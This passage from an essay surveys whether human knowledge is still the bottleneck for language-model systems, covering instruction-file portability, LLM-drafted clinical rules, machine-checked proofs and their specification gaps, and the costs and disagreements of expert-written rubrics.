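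The same instruction file may work differently on a new model. Eliav placed identical rules either in the system prompt, which sets a model's standing instructions, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message increased the share that Claude Haiku obeyed by 6.6 percentage points and reduced Gemini Flash's share by 8.7. A developer who had chosen the better position for one model could get worse results after switching to the other. Kutomanov's review describes older models that differed in whether they favoured early or late items in a list.

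The mistakes that need correcting also change from one model to another. On six of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, one agent had mixed results while the other always passed or always failed. In Arize's tests, DeepSeek's model dropped instructions when there were too many, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. An instruction to think harder might help DeepSeek's model but make Gemini's problem worse.

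Some old corrections will be unnecessary. A team that cut its guidance to 200 instructions in 2025, because models lost track beyond that, may no longer need the limit. But if the guidance file records instructions without reasons, the team can't tell from the file which lines made up for a weakness in an old model and which describe the project and should stay whatever model the team uses.

These studies compare models, but none of them followed one team's corrections from an old model to its replacement. So we don't know what share of an instruction file typically stops working, becomes unnecessary or starts to do harm when the model changes.

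## Are people's reasons still the bottleneck?

When Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in 1977, an engineer had to get every rule from a specialist and program it into the system. Researchers now disagree about whether this is still the slowest step. Some think giving machines human knowledge was never worth the effort. Others think language models know enough to write the rules themselves with a little guidance. A third group thinks writing rules has become easy and the bottleneck is now judging whether the result is right.

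### Knowledge against computation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, makes the first case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually win "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. He gives four examples:

- **Chess.** The computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game.
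- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
- **Vision.** Neural networks replaced methods that looked for features people had chosen, such as edges.

In each case, Sutton writes, human knowledge helped at first, progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning.

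Several results from research on human reasons fit this pattern. Rules learned from cases beat the pathologists' rules at diagnosing soybean diseases, and KBANN's advantage from human rules disappeared once it had thousands of examples of splice junctions. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that learning systems still relied on people's knowledge. Image networks, for instance, worked well partly because their designers had built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture.

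A more important objection for human corrections is that all four examples came with a measure of success. In chess, everyone agrees on who won and the rules stay the same, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times. XCON could not have learned from self-play what Digital's next disk drive needed. Computation alone also can't establish whether a programming team prefers single quotes, or whether stained teeth are an acceptable side effect of treating a child's infection. The bitter lesson is about how to reach a goal, so it doesn't cover the many human reasons that are about which goal to pursue.

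A supporter of Sutton could answer that a model can learn people's standards from their behaviour, as it learns everything else. There is now some evidence for this, but somebody still has to choose whose behaviour the model should learn from.

### Models that write the rules

Expert systems needed people to translate knowledge into a form the program could use, and language models can now do much of this. Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*, describe a system from the company Color Health that works out which tests a newly diagnosed cancer patient needs before treatment. It combines a language model with an expert system:

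1. A language model reads a published guideline and extracts the possible recommendations, the questions that decide between them, and a logical rule for each recommendation. Experts review the result.
2. For each patient, a model answers the questions from the medical records with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and cites the sentences it relied on.
3. An ordinary program applies the rules to the answers.
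4. A clinician checks the answers and the recommended tests.

The researchers tried it on the records of 50 breast cancer and 50 colon cancer patients, each at two points in time. A physician employed by Color changed 2.1% of 12,532 answers and 4.5% of 2,971 recommendations. The median time per patient was under 7.5 minutes. The researchers also found that experts needed to correct newer models' draft rules less.

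A clinician would need to change plans more often than the 4.5% suggests. Each plan had about 15 recommendations, so if the changes were spread at random, about half the plans would have needed at least one (1 − 0.955¹⁵ ≈ 0.5). It is also easier to accept a recommendation on the screen than to think of one that is missing. The company was also testing its own product, with only one reviewer.

In other studies, models supply the knowledge as well as translate it. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ask a model for concepts related to a topic and how they are connected, then repeat this for each new concept. A program turns the answers into statements in Prolog, a logic programming language, for an expert to check. Of the 250 statements they verified, 99.2% were correct. By their own calculation, a sample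 of this size only supports 95% confidence that at least 90.6% of such statements are correct. A reviewer of 1,000 statements might therefore need to find anywhere from 8 errors to more than 90.

Such errors can be hard to notice. The paper itself says that XCON was written in Prolog, which is plausible but wrong, since McDermott used OPS4 and then OPS5.

True statements also may not be enough to make good decisions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), four standard learning methods each classified 86.9% of patients correctly, and IF-THEN rules written by language models did noticeably worse. The published figures are consistent with a test set of only 61 patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

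Checking the rules against data seems to make a large difference. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 propose rules for short checklists for doctors to use at the bedside. A program kept a rule only if it helped tell patients apart and did not overlap too much with rules already kept. A model then removed medically implausible rules and assembled the checklist, using feedback from the data.

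They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Decision tree trained on the data | 0.73 |
| Model proposes rules, data decide | 0.71 |
| Model writes the rules without these checks | 0.59 |

The checklists also did better than established clinical scores in two further tests on patients from a different source. One checklist predicts deaths among people with cystic fibrosis. It gives a point for each of four conditions, and two points mean high risk. Two of the conditions are lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value and lung function at or below 30%. Anyone at 30% or below meets both, so the checklist roughly contains a simple threshold that doctors already used and adds other ways to reach high risk.

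### What experts do and what they say

Language models can also try to infer an expert's reasons from the expert's decisions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tutors' replies to children's maths mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their method in three steps. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and had it list the steps the experts seemed to follow.

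They then gave novice tutors one of these sets of steps, or none, and compared the novices' replies with experts' replies to the same mistakes. Each group had 85 to 99 people, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10.

| Guidance for novices | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
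| Steps GPT-4o inferred from conversations | −0.09 (slightly above) |

This repeats the soybean result, with the important difference that GPT-4o wrote advice people could use, while Michalski and Chilausky's program learned rules a computer could apply. In the third row, the model saw no tutoring but still wrote steps about as useful as the ones from the interviews, which means much of what the experts managed to say was already common knowledge.

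But the advantage over the experts' steps was mostly in tone. Novices who used the inferred steps wrote more caring replies, but Cho and colleagues found no significant difference in how useful the replies were. The inferred steps included acknowledging the student's effort and ending with encouragement. The experts' steps listed encouragement only as one option among many, perhaps because the experts thought it too obvious to stress.

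These studies support the claim that models can draft rules, but not that a short reason is usually enough. Both models relied on knowledge that people had already supplied. Color's model worked from guidelines that committees of specialists had written, and GPT-4o had hundreds of expert replies to learn from. The advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why* are better evidence that a small amount of explanation can have a large effect, although they also drew on a long document.

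### Proofs that check themselves

A model's draft is most useful when a program can check whether it is right. Formal verification makes this possible for software by proving mathematically that it has a stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software. With the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

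Nobody has to read those 180 million lines. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that people can examine thoroughly. The same approach works in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, a task mathematicians had been working on together since 2024.

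A checker should also reduce the work of upkeep. When someone changes a program, the old proof may no longer fit it, and the checker will reject it. The thyroid alert in Boston had no such check, so it failed for years before anyone noticed. When the checker rejects a proof, a model can try to repair it without an expert. The Anthropic project shows how fast a model can write proofs, but it doesn't show how much work they will need over several years.

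The checker cannot choose what to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the programs exit normally, without crashing. The proofs cover 239 particular ways of running the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't establish that the libraries give the right answers. "Does not crash" was a convenient property to prove because it means the same thing for every program.

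In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that the bottleneck has therefore moved to the specification, the formal statement of what the software should do. They give an example from another 2026 study, in which a model had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's version specified that x was a natural number. No natural number gives 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true, and any conclusion can be proved from it. The checker would therefore accept a proof of the model's version, even though the original claim is false.

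Explanation-based learning had the same weakness when its theory contained a false rule. The problem is also common in practice. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics passed the checker 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar gap in security software. A coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of the software, and a program checked 49,280 proof obligations. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand, but the proofs did not cover several critical defects.

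Some companies have divided the work accordingly. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, agents write the proofs, and people mainly review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards and the main properties. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* goes further and recommends writing the trusted definitions by hand.

Cryptography at least has written standards. Most of what people correct in a language model is more like a user interface, which has no single definition of "correct" to prove. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engine has a clear job, but a good seat depends on taste, guidelines and what the driver wants.

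### Experts who write the marking scheme

Where no proof is possible, developers often pay experts to write rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as whether a reply about chest pain tells the person to get emergency help. A language model then grades answers against the list. A criterion is a human-provided reason in almost the same sense as an expert's rule, but it describes what a good answer contains instead of how to produce one. This is easier for experts to describe, as R1's experts showed when they spotted mistakes in its output that they had never thought to warn McDermott about.

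The best-known example is HealthBench, which tests medical conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its 48,562 criteria, or about 185 each. XCON had far fewer rules (6,200), but most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation and don't interact.

Writing good criteria takes time, and first drafts of criteria seem to be about as unreliable as first drafts of rules. For *ProfBench* (2025), people with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the question and criteria and grading three answers. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model flagged possible faults in experts' criteria, and an expert then kept, rewrote, split, merged or deleted each one. Most rubrics needed two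 or three rounds.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the clearest costs. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric, or $92,000 in total. A model wrote rubrics for two cents each, and in later experiments using them did not reduce agreement about how to rank the AI systems under test. These are the costs of single projects, so they don't show how much the industry spends on expert annotation or whether the total is rising.

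The two-cent rubrics cast doubt on the view that judgement is the scarce step, because a model may be able to supply it too. But the researchers could trust the cheap rubrics only because they had the clinicians' rubrics to compare them with. In future, experts might need to write far fewer rubrics, using them to check the model's. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for new kinds of cases, and probably for new models.

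### Which difficulties remain

Translation, one of the old difficulties, is now much easier because a model can turn whole guidelines into logic for experts to review. Ordinary cases are also less of a problem, because models have already learned most of what a textbook or a typical interview would provide.

Disagreement between experts is a different kind of difficulty, because a model that knows what both sides think still can't tell which one to follow. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, judged whether an answer met a criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They said "yes" 77% of the time, and two people who said "yes" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians' disagreement rate was only a little over a third lower than that. Several physicians had approved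 the 34 criteria beforehand, so the disagreement was about how to apply them.

Judgements about values are harder still. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether particular clinical choices promoted a value, violated it or did neither. Pairs of physicians agreed 59% of the time. Most disagreements were between "neither" and one of the other answers, but in 17% of them (about 7% of all comparisons), one physician said the choice promoted the value and the other said it violated it.

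Older projects such as PUFF avoided disagreement between experts by relying on one expert. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each criterion, and it stays in the rubric if at least two want to keep it. The vote determines what goes in the rubric, but it doesn't show that an outvoted expert was wrong.

Experts' disagreements sometimes make no difference to performance. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) had two experts separately review the same model-written rules for a software-tuning task. One ended up with eight rules and the other with six, but the two sets performed equally well. The researchers could measure performance, so they didn't have to decide which expert was right.

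Experts also still leave some of their standards unstated. Of the 125 valid corrections to Color's recommendations, 49 went against or beyond the guideline. In one case, the system recommended a PET-CT scan because the patient had kidney failure and an enlarged heart, which it counted as signs that the cancer had spread. The clinician removed the scan because neither condition came from the cancer. The rule didn't say that the signs had to be caused by the cancer, probably because that seemed too obvious to write down.

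People often find such standards only by using what they have written. In *iRULER* (2026), participants wrote a rubric and then used it to revise an essay. One noticed that the "organisation" score was also prompting grammar changes, and narrowed its definition to structure. The same thing happened to Cho and colleagues, even though they study unstated knowledge. They took their definition of a useful reply from earlier work, then had to add that a reply should not simply give the student the answer.

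A more capable model can propose these missing conditions, and may well think of more than a tired expert would. But it can't confirm that the expert wants them, because the expert's agreement is part of what makes a standard right, which isn't true of a fact about the world.

When facts change, models get them wrong partly because they lack current information. Garrido-Merchán and Puente describe a model that, about two weeks after Pope Francis died, still said he was alive because its training data predated his death. Searching for current information solves this in simple cases. Medical guidelines are harder because they change often and hospitals adopt new versions on their own schedules. Al-Dajani and colleagues cite more than 200 updates in a single year to the nearly 90 guidelines of one US cancer network.

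Color's system therefore keeps dated versions of each guideline and lets a hospital add its own rules on top of the national ones. The hospital's rule can take priority when the two conflict, but the researchers warn that it may also accidentally override part of a national rule, a problem that XCON's maintainers would have recognised. A model can draft an updated rule in minutes, but someone at the hospital has to decide when it takes effect.

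Rubrics need the same upkeep. If a guideline stops recommending a drug and nobody changes the criterion that rewards mentioning it, a model that follows the new guideline will score lower. Training on those scores will then teach the model the old advice.
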